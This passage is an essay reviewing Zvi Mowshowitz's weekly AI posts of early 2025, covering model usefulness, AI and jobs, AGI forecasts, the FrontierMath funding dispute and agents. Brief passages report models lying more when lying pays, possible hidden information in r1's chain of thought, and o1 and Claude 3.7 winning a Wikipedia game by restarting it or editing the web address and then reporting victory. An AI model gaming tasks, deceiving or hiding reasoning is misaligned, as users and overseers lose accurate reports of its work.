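# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI posts, January to March 2025: usefulness, jobs, AGI timelines, chips and policy

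## What the weekly posts are and how they argue

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter best known for its long, numbered Thursday posts on the week's AI news. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast Cognitive Revolution, called him an "information hyperprocessor" in the episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. By the episode *Is o3 AGI?*, Mowshowitz had appeared nine times, a record for the show. He uses the newest models daily and argues with many of the people he quotes. He also takes seriously existential risk, the possibility that AI kills humanity or permanently takes control of its future.

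He opens each post with a few lines on what he considers the main news of the week. *AI #99*, published on January 16, 2025, opened with President Biden's departure and his last two proposals, which were for giant AI data centers on federal land and new rules on who could have which AI chips. A week later, with a new administration in office, Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #100*, told readers that if they read about one thing that week, it should be r1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and it had become his first choice for a large share of his questions. Two weeks after that, in *AI #102*, he described the DeepSeek craze as already over and reported that his reasoning questions now went to OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Google's Flash Thinking.

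In late February, Mowshowitz was worried about mass dismissals at NIST, the US standards agency, which housed the government's testing body for advanced models. *AI #105* then covered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Amazon's promised Alexa+ assistant. *AI #106* opened with a series of letdowns and delays. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was no great advance, a judge had put OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in doubt, and Apple was slow to improve Siri. On March 13 he wrote about Manus, a heavily promoted AI agent (a system that uses software itself to carry out a task over many steps), and found very little in it beyond Claude in a wrapper.

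The full run for the quarter is:

- AI #97, January 2: "4"
- AI #98, January 9: "World Ends With Six Word Story"
- *AI #99*, January 16: "Farewell to Biden"
- *AI #100*, January 23: "Meet the New Boss"
- AI #101, January 30: "The Shallow End"
- *AI #102*, February 6: "Made in America"
- AI #103, February 13: "Show Me the Money"
- AI #104, February 20: "American State Capacity on the Brink"
- *AI #105*, February 27: "Hey There Alexa"
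- *AI #106*, March 6: "Not So Fast"
- AI #107, March 13: "The Misplaced Hype Machine"
- AI #108, March 20: "Straight Line on a Graph"
- AI #109, March 27: "Google Fails Marketing Forever"

### The fixed sections

A long table of contents follows the opening, with 25 sections in *AI #100* and 31 in *AI #102*. The two posts share sixteen headings. Several of these had already appeared in *AI #94*, from December 2024, and *AI #161 Part 1*, from 2026, still begins with the same heading, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility."

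"Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's name for the ordinary practical value people get from today's AI, and the section collects reports of it, such as a homeowner using chatbots to read an insurer's documents after the California wildfires. Its counterpart, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility," collects the failures. A sceptic will find plenty of material there, though usually with an explanation of why the failure is temporary or the user's own fault. In *AI #100*, he introduced the failures as what people must put up with until the upgrades arrive, and in *AI #105* he wrote that the leading cause of not getting any utility is not trying.

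"They Took Our Jobs" covers employment and wages, and much of it is economics. In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz set out and answered the writer Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that human labor will keep some value however good AI becomes. "Quiet Speculations" covers forecasts, including predictions of AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence by staff at the leading laboratories. AGI is roughly AI that can do all the mental work people can do, though speakers define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The section also covers smaller predictions. In *AI #105*, he discussed the prediction that authors would soon accept a model's edits without looking at them, and called any writer who did so within the year insane.

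Laws, executive orders and lobbying go under "The Quest for Sane Regulations," a heading that implies existing policy is not sane. "Rhetorical Innovation" covers how people argue about AI. In *AI #102*, Mowshowitz summarized that section by advising his own side to attack those who put everyone at risk, but only when they deserve it. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" collects public statements of concern about existential risk, including one from the pope in the same post. A companion section for people who are less worried usually follows. Even the fixed headings depend on the week's material, and *AI #99* included only the companion section.

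The sections appear in nearly the same order every week. What chatbots can do now usually comes first, followed by jobs and legislation, then human extinction near the end, and finally a section of jokes.

### Quotation, comment, verdict

Within each section, Mowshowitz usually quotes somebody else's post on X, the social network, and then replies to it. One item in *AI #100* shows the full procedure. The economist Robin Hanson had shared a news report about a new history test for language models, on which the best model scored 46 percent, supposedly little better than guessing. Mowshowitz quoted Hanson, and then Tyler Cowen, another economist, who asked why anyone would test so old a model. Next he quoted the essayist Gwern, who pointed out that guessing would score 25 percent and asked how human historians did. Gwern's point about the baseline is correct. Someone who knew 28 percent of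 the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 46 percent.

The researchers had tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama and Google's lightweight Gemini 1.5 Flash, none of them a reasoning model. Mowshowitz picked a sample question at random and tried it on other AI systems. The question was whether leasing was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a polity called "Funan II" between 540 and 640 CE. Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that nobody knows. OpenAI's o1 found no direct evidence and guessed "inferred absent," while Claude Sonnet replied that the question was so obscure that it might make something up. The test's answer was based on an inscription about land given to a temple, in which the donor seems to have kept some right over the land. Mowshowitz called that evidence thin and agreed with Gwern that most historians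 would have had no idea.

Mowshowitz's argument refutes the headline, but it is a weaker defense of the models. He tried only one question, and none of the newer systems he consulted gave the researchers' answer either, so the item doesn't show how well a reasoning model would have done on the whole test.

He filed the item under the heading "We Tested Older LLMs and Are Framing It As a Failure" and sighed that this was happening again. The week before, in *AI #99*, he had written a mock dialogue about a *New Scientist* report of January 2, 2025 that models often failed to take a complete medical history. The paper behind the report was submitted in August 2023 and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models. In the same item, he granted that the test's core idea, matching the conditions of real consultations, was good. He objected to the delay of about sixteen months between submission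 and headline, during which the technology had moved on.

Mowshowitz also quotes views he disagrees with. When a user demanded that Anthropic, then short of computing power, let customers bid against each other for access, he called the stance very reasonable and then rejected it. He argued that an auction would bring in the most revenue now, but that a company with limited capacity does better to keep customers who can count on it. He sometimes responds to a claim by considering who is making it. In *AI #102*, he quoted in full Cowen's praise of o1 pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month model, and replied that it happened to suit Cowen's kind of economics questions but not the things Mowshowitz himself was curious about.

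### What he moved into separate posts

Mowshowitz covered most of the quarter's biggest stories in separate posts. He gave one each to r1, Stargate (a claimed $500 billion private investment in American AI infrastructure), the Paris AI summit in February, Claude 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 in March. In the week of *AI #102* he published three, on o3-mini, OpenAI's Deep Research (a tool that searches the web and writes a long report), and the risk that people gradually lose control to AI.

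When a model release had its own post, the weekly posts covered the aftermath. *AI #100* has a section of further notes on r1, largely about whether its written chain of thought carries hidden information. Janus, a pseudonymous student of model behavior, suspected that it did. Mowshowitz hadn't noticed this himself and left the question open. Two weeks later, the weekly post had three more sections on DeepSeek, including one on what its models had really cost, because he thought the famous figure of $6 million was highly misleading. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* started from the launch announcement, in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the model was giant, expensive and unlikely to crush benchmarks. The weekly post covered the remaining material, such as a critic's thoughts on whether GPT-4.5 has taste.

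He sometimes held back even the leftover material, as when *AI #105* left out the newer reports on Claude 3.7 because he wanted to group them later. The weekly posts are therefore a poor record of the quarter's main events if read alone, but a much better one of the arguments that no single event settled, which he could return to each Thursday as new material came in.

### Enthusiasm and fear

Mowshowitz is optimistic about AI at roughly its present level and afraid of what comes after it, and both attitudes appear within single posts. In *AI #105* he called AI the best educational tool ever invented, and a few sections earlier he said, without arguing for it, that AI eventually has all the jobs. His discussion of Deep Research in that post shows both attitudes most clearly. He found the tool highly useful because it was so much cheaper and faster than doing the work oneself. He also went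 through OpenAI's safety document for it, which showed that it had beaten OpenAI's earlier models on hacking tests and that results on biological risk were slowly rising. He agreed with OpenAI's rating of medium risk, and took the results as more evidence that "we are getting close to the danger zone."

These positions are compatible because they apply to different levels of AI ability. In *AI #99* he told of a girl whose doctor and radiologist saw no fracture in her X-ray. The chatbot Grok identified one, and a wrist specialist confirmed it. He advised using AI this way, as a second opinion that a doctor then verifies. This works only if the person checking can judge the AI's answer, and one of his fixed headings, "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult," covers the case where people no longer can. He also saw early signs of trouble in existing systems. *AI #106* describes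 an experiment that put models in situations where lying was advantageous, and larger models tended to lie more. He concluded that there is no known way to make a language model not lie. Claude 3.7 was the most honest model tested, and it was among the four tools he was mostly using that week.

### Complaints about the format

In June 2025 Mowshowitz split one week's post in two because it had grown so long. He said he did not plan to do this regularly and would again raise his standard for what to include. This puzzled a reader on LessWrong, a forum where the posts also appear, because the existing standard seemed very low. Much of the "news", the reader said, was "random tweets" by people in or near the rationalist community, the writers around that forum. Another reader compared the posts to academic papers, which are worth skimming in the long run even if only one percent of the text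 deserves attention, and added that Mowshowitz has at least done the searching. A third agreed with the complaint and asked for more statistics and technical reports. Length seems to have remained a problem, since *AI #161 Part 1* was also only part of a post.

The complaint describes the posts from early 2025 fairly well, but in this field a post on X is sometimes the primary source. *AI #102* reproduces an exchange in which Janus objected that models kept citing an OpenAI guideline requiring them to call themselves non-conscious. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, answered that the model had apparently invented the guideline and that the company's actual specification called for the opposite. A reader waiting for a technical report might never have learned this. The same post includes an anecdote about somebody's friend who lost a job to an AI research assistant, which Janus thought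 read like badly written fake dialogue. Mowshowitz took no position on whether it was true and said that this kind of thing was about to be very real. He may be right, but the anecdote is not evidence for that if it was invented.

Writing quickly also makes the posts less accurate, and commenters correct some of the errors. In *AI #106* Mowshowitz covered a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He wrote that the judge considered it a toss-up whether Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the case, and that if he did, he was a strong favorite to win, with odds of at least 75 percent. A commenter who checked the order replied that the judge had found Musk's standing sufficient for the purposes of that motion, and that the toss-up was over the more basic question of whether a charitable trust that OpenAI could have breached had ever existed.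 The passages the commenter quoted support that reading and remove most of the basis for the 75 percent figure.

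## How useful the models were, and what they would do to jobs

In February 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote two short blog posts about OpenAI's newest products. In Marginal Revolution's *o1 pro* (2025), he ranked that model above every other publicly available source of knowledge except Deep Research. He could stump it on economics only with very artificial questions, and he thought it would beat him and all his readers in an economics test. In Marginal Revolution's *Deep Research* (2025), he said the tool had written him ten-page papers in five or six minutes, and he compared them to what a good PhD-level assistant might produce in a week or two. He thought one paper, on David Ricardo's theory of rent, was better than the other sources he checked online, and he used it in his class on the history of economic thought. He saw no errors and no signs of originality.

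Mowshowitz, whose own questions suited reasoning models less well, offered two reasons for Cowen's enthusiasm about Deep Research. Cowen reads faster than anyone, so the padding in a 30-page report takes him little time. He has also long favored formal sources, so it mattered less to him that Deep Research couldn't open sites like Reddit and Substack. Neither reason explains why he found no mistakes in the reports. Other users reported plenty of invented facts, and Mowshowitz would have expected someone as knowledgeable as Cowen to catch more of them. He wondered whether topic selection, prompting or luck was responsible. Topic selection seems a likely explanation, since Cowen had asked about Ricardo's theory of rent, which textbooks have explained for generations.

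The best case against Deep Research that Mowshowitz had seen came from a commenter who found it mostly useless because it accepted no uploaded files and searched the medical literature badly. Mowshowitz considered these problems very solvable and advised people to ask the questions the tool could handle. That is sensible advice for users, but judging the tool's usefulness by those questions is generous, because almost any tool does well on questions chosen to suit it.

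Estimates of the overall benefit varied just as much. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, guessed that AI made him 20 to 50 percent more productive, while another researcher estimated his gain at 20 percent at most. Mowshowitz said it increased his coding productivity more than tenfold but barely sped up his writing. He attributed the coding gain to being bad at much of coding, which suggests that the boost depends a good deal on how weak the user already was.

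### The Nigerian tutoring trial

All of these are people's impressions of their own work. *AI #99* had better evidence, from a randomized trial in Nigeria. The business professor Ethan Mollick summarized the result as two years of typical learning from six weeks of after-school tutoring with GPT-4. According to the item, the trial was a pilot on narrow topics, with no long-term measurements and no full paper yet. Mowshowitz wrote that a revolution was coming.

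*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, May 2025) reports a trial that offered places by lottery to first-year senior secondary students, typically 15 years old, at nine public schools in Benin City. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot. Teachers gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task. On the final test, the students offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to lift an average student to about the 62nd percentile. That test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English, the main subject, was smaller, at 0.24 standard deviations. On the schools' own English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had, the gain was 0.21.

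The "two years" comes from comparing 0.31 with what a Nigerian student usually gains in a year of school, which by this conversion is only about 0.15. Mowshowitz noticed this and asked what it implied about typical learning.

The trial has several weaknesses. Only 64 percent of the students offered a place and 50 percent of the control group took the final test. De Simone and colleagues tried two standard corrections and still found a positive effect. One school supplied a third of the sample, and without it the estimate falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but that mainly makes an estimate less certain and doesn't by itself halve it. The control group also received no extra teaching, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. The researchers doubt that the hours alone explain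 the result, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, and they propose a further trial with human tutors to find out.

Mollick had said that girls who started out behind gained most. The paper reports larger gains for girls but notes that one low-scoring girls' school may be driving the result. Overall, students with better earlier grades gained more. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (San Martin and Sajid, 2025), a World Bank check of the calculations, reproduced every table and figure. The arithmetic is sound, but such a check can't correct flaws in the trial's design. The trial is good evidence that supervised tutoring with a chatbot helped these students, but weaker evidence of how much the chatbot itself contributed.

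### Studies of outdated models

Nobody complained that GPT-4 was already an old model when Mollick publicized the trial, because the result was positive. Newer models can probably do what an old model could, and they may also succeed where it failed. This is the best argument for Mowshowitz's complaint about the history test on which the top model scored 46 percent.

The researchers' conclusion was more cautious than the headline. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues built the test from Seshat, a databank with 36,000 entries on more than 600 past societies. They tested seven models, the weakest of which scored 33.6 percent, and concluded that the models did better than guessing but fell short of experts. They presented the work at a 2024 conference, so they could hardly have tested o1 pro, the model Cowen recommended.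 The complaint is fairer against people who cited the score in January 2025 as news about AI in general.

Mowshowitz also doubted the questions, including the one about leasing in Funan. He asked Claude whether Egypt had "tribute" around 300 BCE, and Claude said that Egypt obviously collected taxes but that it was unclear whether they counted as tribute. Claude then guessed that a historian who knew all the facts, but not how Seshat had classified them, would score 60 to 65 percent. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but if it is right, 46 percent is much closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

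The obvious way to settle the matter is to run newer models on the same test. This happened quickly with the medical test that Mowshowitz had complained about a week earlier. He reported that o1-preview scored 93 percent on its multiple-choice questions about written case descriptions, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4. Nobody seems to have rerun the history test in this way. The top three scores on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page are still from 2024 models, and according to *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, nobody had systematically tested o1, o3 or DeepSeek's r1 on historical tasks.

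Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply when the questions moved beyond Western history or required open-ended answers. He concluded that historical reasoning was still beyond frontier models. But he submitted the article in November 2025, so it is now open to Mowshowitz's objection too.

### Would people keep paid work?

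Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that they would rests on comparative advantage, the principle by which a country that is worse at producing everything can still gain from trade with a better one. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI may come to do every task more efficiently than people.
2. The supply of chips, data centers and electricity will still be limited.
3. An AI busy with one task can't do another, so using it always costs the value of its best alternative use.
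4. Wherever that cost is higher than a person's wage, it pays to hire the person.

Suppose an AI does bookkeeping twice as fast as a human, but can also do research worth £60 an hour. An hour of its bookkeeping would replace two hours of human work but give up £60 of research, so its owner should be willing to pay a human bookkeeper up to £30 an hour.

In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz accepted that if people can protect their property and trade freely, and if hiring them costs nothing beyond the wage, many of them will be able to sell their labor for something. But he saw no reason to expect that wage to be much above zero, and people need to earn enough to buy food. He gave the example of horses, which could still do useful work after engines arrived. For most of them, the work was no longer worth the cost of their upkeep, and their numbers collapsed.

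The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, suggested that in 10 to 20 years, one more AI agent equivalent to a human worker might need £0.02 an hour for solar panels, £0.08 an hour for chips and the rent on a fifth of a square meter of desert. Without the rent, that comes to £0.10 an hour. A person competing at that price would earn £200 for a 2,000-hour year, and less than £900 for working every hour of the year. In the bookkeeping example, the owner could run a second AI for £0.10 an hour instead of interrupting the research. Because that AI works twice as fast as the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper's work would be worth at most £0.05 an hour.

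So nearly everything depends on the second premise and on how limited the supply of computing is. Roon, the OpenAI employee, said he used to believe Tabarrok's argument but had come to doubt that chips would stay scarce enough, since models keep getting smaller and cheaper and custom chips could cut costs much more. He thought the argument might hold for a few years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, estimated that it would take 10 to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to match the computing done by the brains of all American adults. Mowshowitz agreed with Roon and thought comparative advantage would give people some extra time.

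Davidad was forecasting the price once supply has caught up with demand, and only for nonphysical work. If demand for AI keeps outrunning the supply of chips, the price of renting chips could stay far above the cost of making them, and wages could stay high too. People, unlike horses, also own property and can vote. Mowshowitz granted that if people stay in control, a society this rich could support everyone, even by reserving jobs for humans at above-market wages. But then redistribution would be keeping people alive, whereas Tabarrok had argued that trade would.

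The journalist Timothy Lee argued that if there aren't enough jobs, governments can give people more money. Some people will spend it on services from other humans, and with enough money there will be work for everybody who wants it. The ten-pence ceiling doesn't apply to this kind of work, because a customer who wants a human waiter isn't choosing between the waiter and an AI. Mowshowitz agreed that some people would have this preference, but he expected AI services to become more humanlike and other goods to compete for the same money. Generous payments would also raise the wage people would demand before taking a job. He wondered why full employment was the goal, if it might amount to paying people to dig holes and fill them in again.

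This seems too dismissive. People already pay more for live music than for recordings, and a rich society could have a lot of such work. But it's hard to say how much, and Lee's argument includes no estimate.

### How much growth?

Many economists who study AI expect far less dramatic effects. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would add only 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula, which adds up the gains from the tasks AI can take over, but interpreted the evidence on those tasks differently. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. A second method, based on earlier technological revolutions, gave them 0.8 to 1.3 points.

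Large productivity gains for some workers can add little to total output. In one of the studies they relied on, customer-service agents at a software firm became about 25 percent more productive within three months of getting an AI assistant. If AI did the same for a tenth of the economy and nothing for the rest, total output would rise by 2.5 percent, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year over a decade. Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks such gains will apply to and how large the gains will be.

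Mowshowitz thought all these numbers too low. He argued that existing AI, with modest extra tools, should already guarantee at least one point a year. Aghion and Bunel had left out AI's effect on the discovery of new ideas, and said this made their median a lower bound. They had also left out obstacles, notably a lack of competition among AI suppliers. Mowshowitz called that worry foolish, since prices were falling tenfold a year. In the same post he covered a longer analysis that predicted 3 to 9 extra points a year for two decades, and found it defensible.

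| Estimate | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 0.68 | 7% |
| Mowshowitz's minimum | 1 | 10% |
| Aghion and Bunel, top of the task-based range | 1.24 | 13% |
| The longer analysis | 3 to 9 | 34% to 137% |

Acemoglu estimated that a decade of AI would add less growth than the economy gets in an ordinary year, an effect that would be very hard to detect in the statistics. Mowshowitz objected mainly that such forecasts assumed AI would stop improving. Models have improved since then, so that assumption is no longer tenable, though slow adoption could still keep growth low.

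Aghion and Bunel also found that firms adopting AI hired more people, even in fields such as accounting and telemarketing. Mowshowitz suspected that these firms were taking business from slower competitors. This is a good objection, because an accounting firm that adopts AI can hire more people even as the total number of accountants falls.

### Thirty percent or everything

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who expected far more, said in January 2025 that he was "50% sure" technology would make everyone unemployed within ten years. He then added that some jobs would survive because customers prefer humans, and that good robots might be hard to build. But his median estimate was that AI would be able to do at least all remote jobs by the end of 2033.

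Wildeford had finished in the top 20 of a large annual forecasting contest three years in a row, which Mowshowitz took as a reason to pay attention. It is some reason, but an annual contest tests predictions about the coming year, and nobody has a track record of predicting the end of most human work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on existential risk, found the forecast improbable on other grounds, since he thought it much easier to imagine everyone dead in ten years than everyone alive and unemployed.

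Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to overtake people at almost everything within two or three years, but took comfort that everyone would be affected together. He would be more worried if AI made 30 percent of human labor obsolete and left the other 70 percent alone. Mowshowitz found this bizarre. He argued that if AI did 30 percent of today's tasks for free and then stopped improving, society would be much richer and most new tasks would still need people. He imagined temporary support for those who lost their jobs, perhaps a four-day week, and roughly full employment again by 2035. The 100 percent case frightened him because AI would also take the new jobs that were supposed to replace the lost ones.

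Mowshowitz has the stronger economic argument, but Amodei's worry was more political. He was concerned about telling one person in three that they are useless while the others carry on as before. A majority that still has its jobs may not want to pay for the rest. Mowshowitz dismissed this as a reshuffling of status, which seems too quick. His scenario also depends on AI stopping at 30 percent. If AI reaches that level in 2030 and keeps going, people may spend two years retraining for work that disappears as they finish.

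### Klarna and the evidence from 2026

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive of Klarna, said in early 2025 that AI could do every job humans do. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, had stopped hiring, cut its headcount by 20 percent, and claimed to be saving $10 million a year. Mowshowitz called the claim that AI could do every job obviously false. He recommended an article by Noam Scheiber of the *New York Times*, who suspected that Siemiatkowski wanted to weaken the unions and impress investors.

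By mid-May, apparently also in 2025, Siemiatkowski put the staff reduction at about 40 percent, according to an item reposted in Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026). He credited AI only in part, because people had also left during the hiring freeze without being replaced. The company has since partly changed course. Karaca's *Şirketlerin "insansız çalışma" hayali duvara çarptı* (2026) describes it as turning back to human workers, and IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists it with Ford among companies rehiring because AI fell short of expectations. Klarna may still employ far fewer people than before, but Mowshowitz was right that AI could not yet do every job there.

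Mowshowitz expected AI to automate many millions of jobs eventually, but he thought AI companies would earn back the money already invested in them before unemployment became a major problem. He reasoned that people often want more work done when it gets cheaper, and that AI companies can also make money from entertainment and education without replacing workers.

The studies published in 2026 mostly fit this forecast, with a possible exception for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount.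 Employers who want fewer people usually stop hiring before they start firing, so an effect should appear first among beginners. But Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the decline there probably has another cause.

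## How soon AGI would come, and whether agents worked

Forecasts about jobs depend heavily on when powerful AI arrives, and in early 2025 the people building it expected it soon. Amodei, who expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two or three years, told CNBC in January that he had never been so confident that very powerful systems were close. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted AI that could match humans at any task in five to ten years. In *AI #108*, Mowshowitz noted that this was slower than many people at the labs expected, and that vocal sceptics were treating the forecast as proof of hype. He thought it showed the opposite, because such an AI would be the most important event in human history even if it took ten years to arrive.

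Some OpenAI employees hinted on X that they knew how to build superintelligence. Sam Altman then wrote that the hype was out of control, that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and that people should cut their expectations "100x." Mowshowitz lowered his expectations only a little, because he assumed Altman was addressing more excitable readers. Janus was already ignoring the hints, and argued that people who had encountered something unprecedented would describe the experience, whereas these employees just announced that something big was coming.

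Altman's post doesn't really contradict his employees. As Mowshowitz read them, they claimed to know how to build superintelligence, not to have it already.

### Sincere forecasts and product claims

In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz told readers to take the labs' repeated claims about the promise and danger of AI "both seriously and literally." He wrote that the labs were biased and might well be wrong, but he was very confident that they meant what they said and knew important things outsiders didn't. He made an exception for companies' claims about their own products, which he considered empty hype until proven otherwise.

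This is a good answer to people who think the labs invented AGI to impress investors, but a weaker reason to believe the dates. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work at an AI lab, so when the staff of three labs agree, some of that agreement comes from who applied for the job. Amodei's two to three years also haven't run out, since counted from January 2025 they end between January 2027 and January 2028.

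Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had published predictions for the end of 2025. In many of them, he said that some flaw would continue to affect generative AI, and Mowshowitz complained that he didn't specify how much. Marcus also made the very safe prediction that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce, and probably less than 5. Mowshowitz pointed out that replacing even a few percent of workers in one year would be a far bigger effect than the half a percentage point of extra growth that Cowen expected.

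Marcus was less confident about some other predictions, which were specific enough to be proved wrong, and Mowshowitz expected many of them to be. Mowshowitz thought there would be a "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, whatever its name, and that AI companies would beat the stock market. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August, though the name alone doesn't show what level it reached.

The forecaster Eli Lifland had expected agents to handle routine computer tasks by the end of 2024, which was too optimistic. Mowshowitz thought agents would reach Lifland's thresholds during 2025. All three men expected agents to remain unreliable outside narrow tasks. Mowshowitz added that agents would be close enough to reliable to be quite useful, and that most humans aren't reliable by this standard either.

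### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

Forecasts about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were easier to check. In January 2025 the forecasting group Sentinel reported a 50 percent chance that OpenAI would score 50 percent on it by the end of the year, a 1 in 6 chance of 75 percent, and a 4 percent chance of 90 percent. Mowshowitz thought these chances were too low, but not crazy. He expected OpenAI's next model to master only the easiest of the set's several difficulty levels, which would not be enough to score 50 percent.

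OpenAI fell short, reporting 40.3 percent for GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025. A miss at even odds is weak evidence about who judged the chances better, but it doesn't support the view that the odds were too low.

The research group Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath test on November 8, 2024, without disclosing that OpenAI was funding it. OpenAI's contract barred Epoch from saying so until around December 20, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25 percent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them.

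OpenAI owned all 300 planned problems, and Epoch had sent it about 200 in early December. The two then agreed to set aside 50 of the remaining 100. For those, OpenAI would receive only the questions, and Epoch would grade the answers from OpenAI's model. Epoch hadn't yet chosen the 50 when its employee Tamay Besiroglu explained this to Mowshowitz in January, so nobody could have used them to check o3's score.

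OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, though only verbally. A commenter called Plex objected that a company that can run the test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between training methods, even without training on the problems. Marcus called the o3 presentation rigged. Daniel Litt, who had written one of the problems, did not feel misled. Mowshowitz suspected that the secrecy came more from habit than from a plan. He thought OpenAI probably demands secrecy from everyone who sells it data, and that it hadn't occurred to anyone there that a public benchmark was different.

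In March he reported that o3-mini scored 11 percent in Epoch's own test, compared with 32 percent in OpenAI's. Different tools or more computing time could explain some of the gap, but it is still a strong reason to distrust what a company says about its own product.

### Agents in early 2025

Agents fell further short of their promise than any other product. Ethan Mollick spent a lot of time with Devin, a coding agent, and a version of Claude that operates a computer, and found both too fragile for complicated tasks. He thought people could either wait for better models or build agents for narrow jobs. Mowshowitz thought a well-designed narrow agent would stay ahead of the general ones for a good while, even if better models eventually made it a waste.

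Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, spent a week with Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, which came with a $200-a-month subscription. It could buy dog food and book a haircut. It answered hundreds of his LinkedIn messages and earned him $1.20 by filling out online surveys. It was bad at open-ended tasks and didn't work on some sites, including YouTube and Reddit. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor tried to get it to do his expense reports, mostly without success. Mowshowitz called Operator a fun toy and guessed that agents would become "something pretty powerful" after one or two more iterations of the underlying model and its training.

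In March the journalist Kelsey Piper reached a similar verdict on Manus. She thought such tools would change how people shop, probably in 2026, but not at their current quality. Mowshowitz agreed that below a certain level of reliability it is easier to do the job yourself. Errors accumulate, so an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 36 percent of the time.

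The failures could also be hard to notice. In one contest, models had to get from Wikipedia's page on the Norwegian Sea to its page on karaoke by clicking links. GPT-4.5 visited 47 pages and ran out of time, and the model behind Operator minimized the browser and couldn't get it back. OpenAI's o1 accidentally restarted the game and saw a link to the karaoke page there, while Claude 3.7 edited the web address, and both reported that they had won.

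Mowshowitz predicted in *AI #99* that by the end of 2025 Gmail would have a button or command that got an AI to schedule a meeting. He expected the AI to at least draft the email, and probably to handle the whole exchange and create the calendar event. In October 2025 Google introduced "Help me schedule," which suggests times from the user's calendar and books the one the recipient picks. That meets his minimum, though the AI doesn't negotiate on anyone's behalf.

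### The case against fully autonomous agents

While most people complained that agents didn't work, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued in February 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous ones. They divided agents into levels by how much control the user gives up, and compared the benefits and risks at each level. They concluded that the risks to people increase with autonomy, and they were most worried about threats to human life. A fully autonomous agent, the top level, can write and run its own code beyond any limits set in advance, so it could override human control.

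Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion. He mocked the list of harms, which included biased outputs and leaked data, because he thought giving up all control would probably get everyone killed. His serious objection was that autonomous agents will be highly useful, so anyone who refuses to build or use them risks losing to those who do. He added that keeping a human in the loop slows the work, and that the human soon approves everything without looking, as many programmers already did with AI-written code. He saw no natural line between the top level and the one below it, and no way to enforce such a line against people running freely downloadable models.

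None of this shows that building such agents would be acceptable, and Mowshowitz didn't claim it did. He asked for a workable rule and admitted he couldn't think of one. Making operators pay for the damage their agents do would avoid the need to define autonomy, but it would do little about the harm he feared most, because nobody would survive to claim compensation.

### A straight line on a graph

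Trials of agents depend a lot on which errands people choose. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a more systematic measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one of the shortest, the model picks out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In one of the longest, it speeds up a program for testing financial trades, which takes eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and tried them on 13 models released since 2019. For each model they then fitted a curve:

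log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

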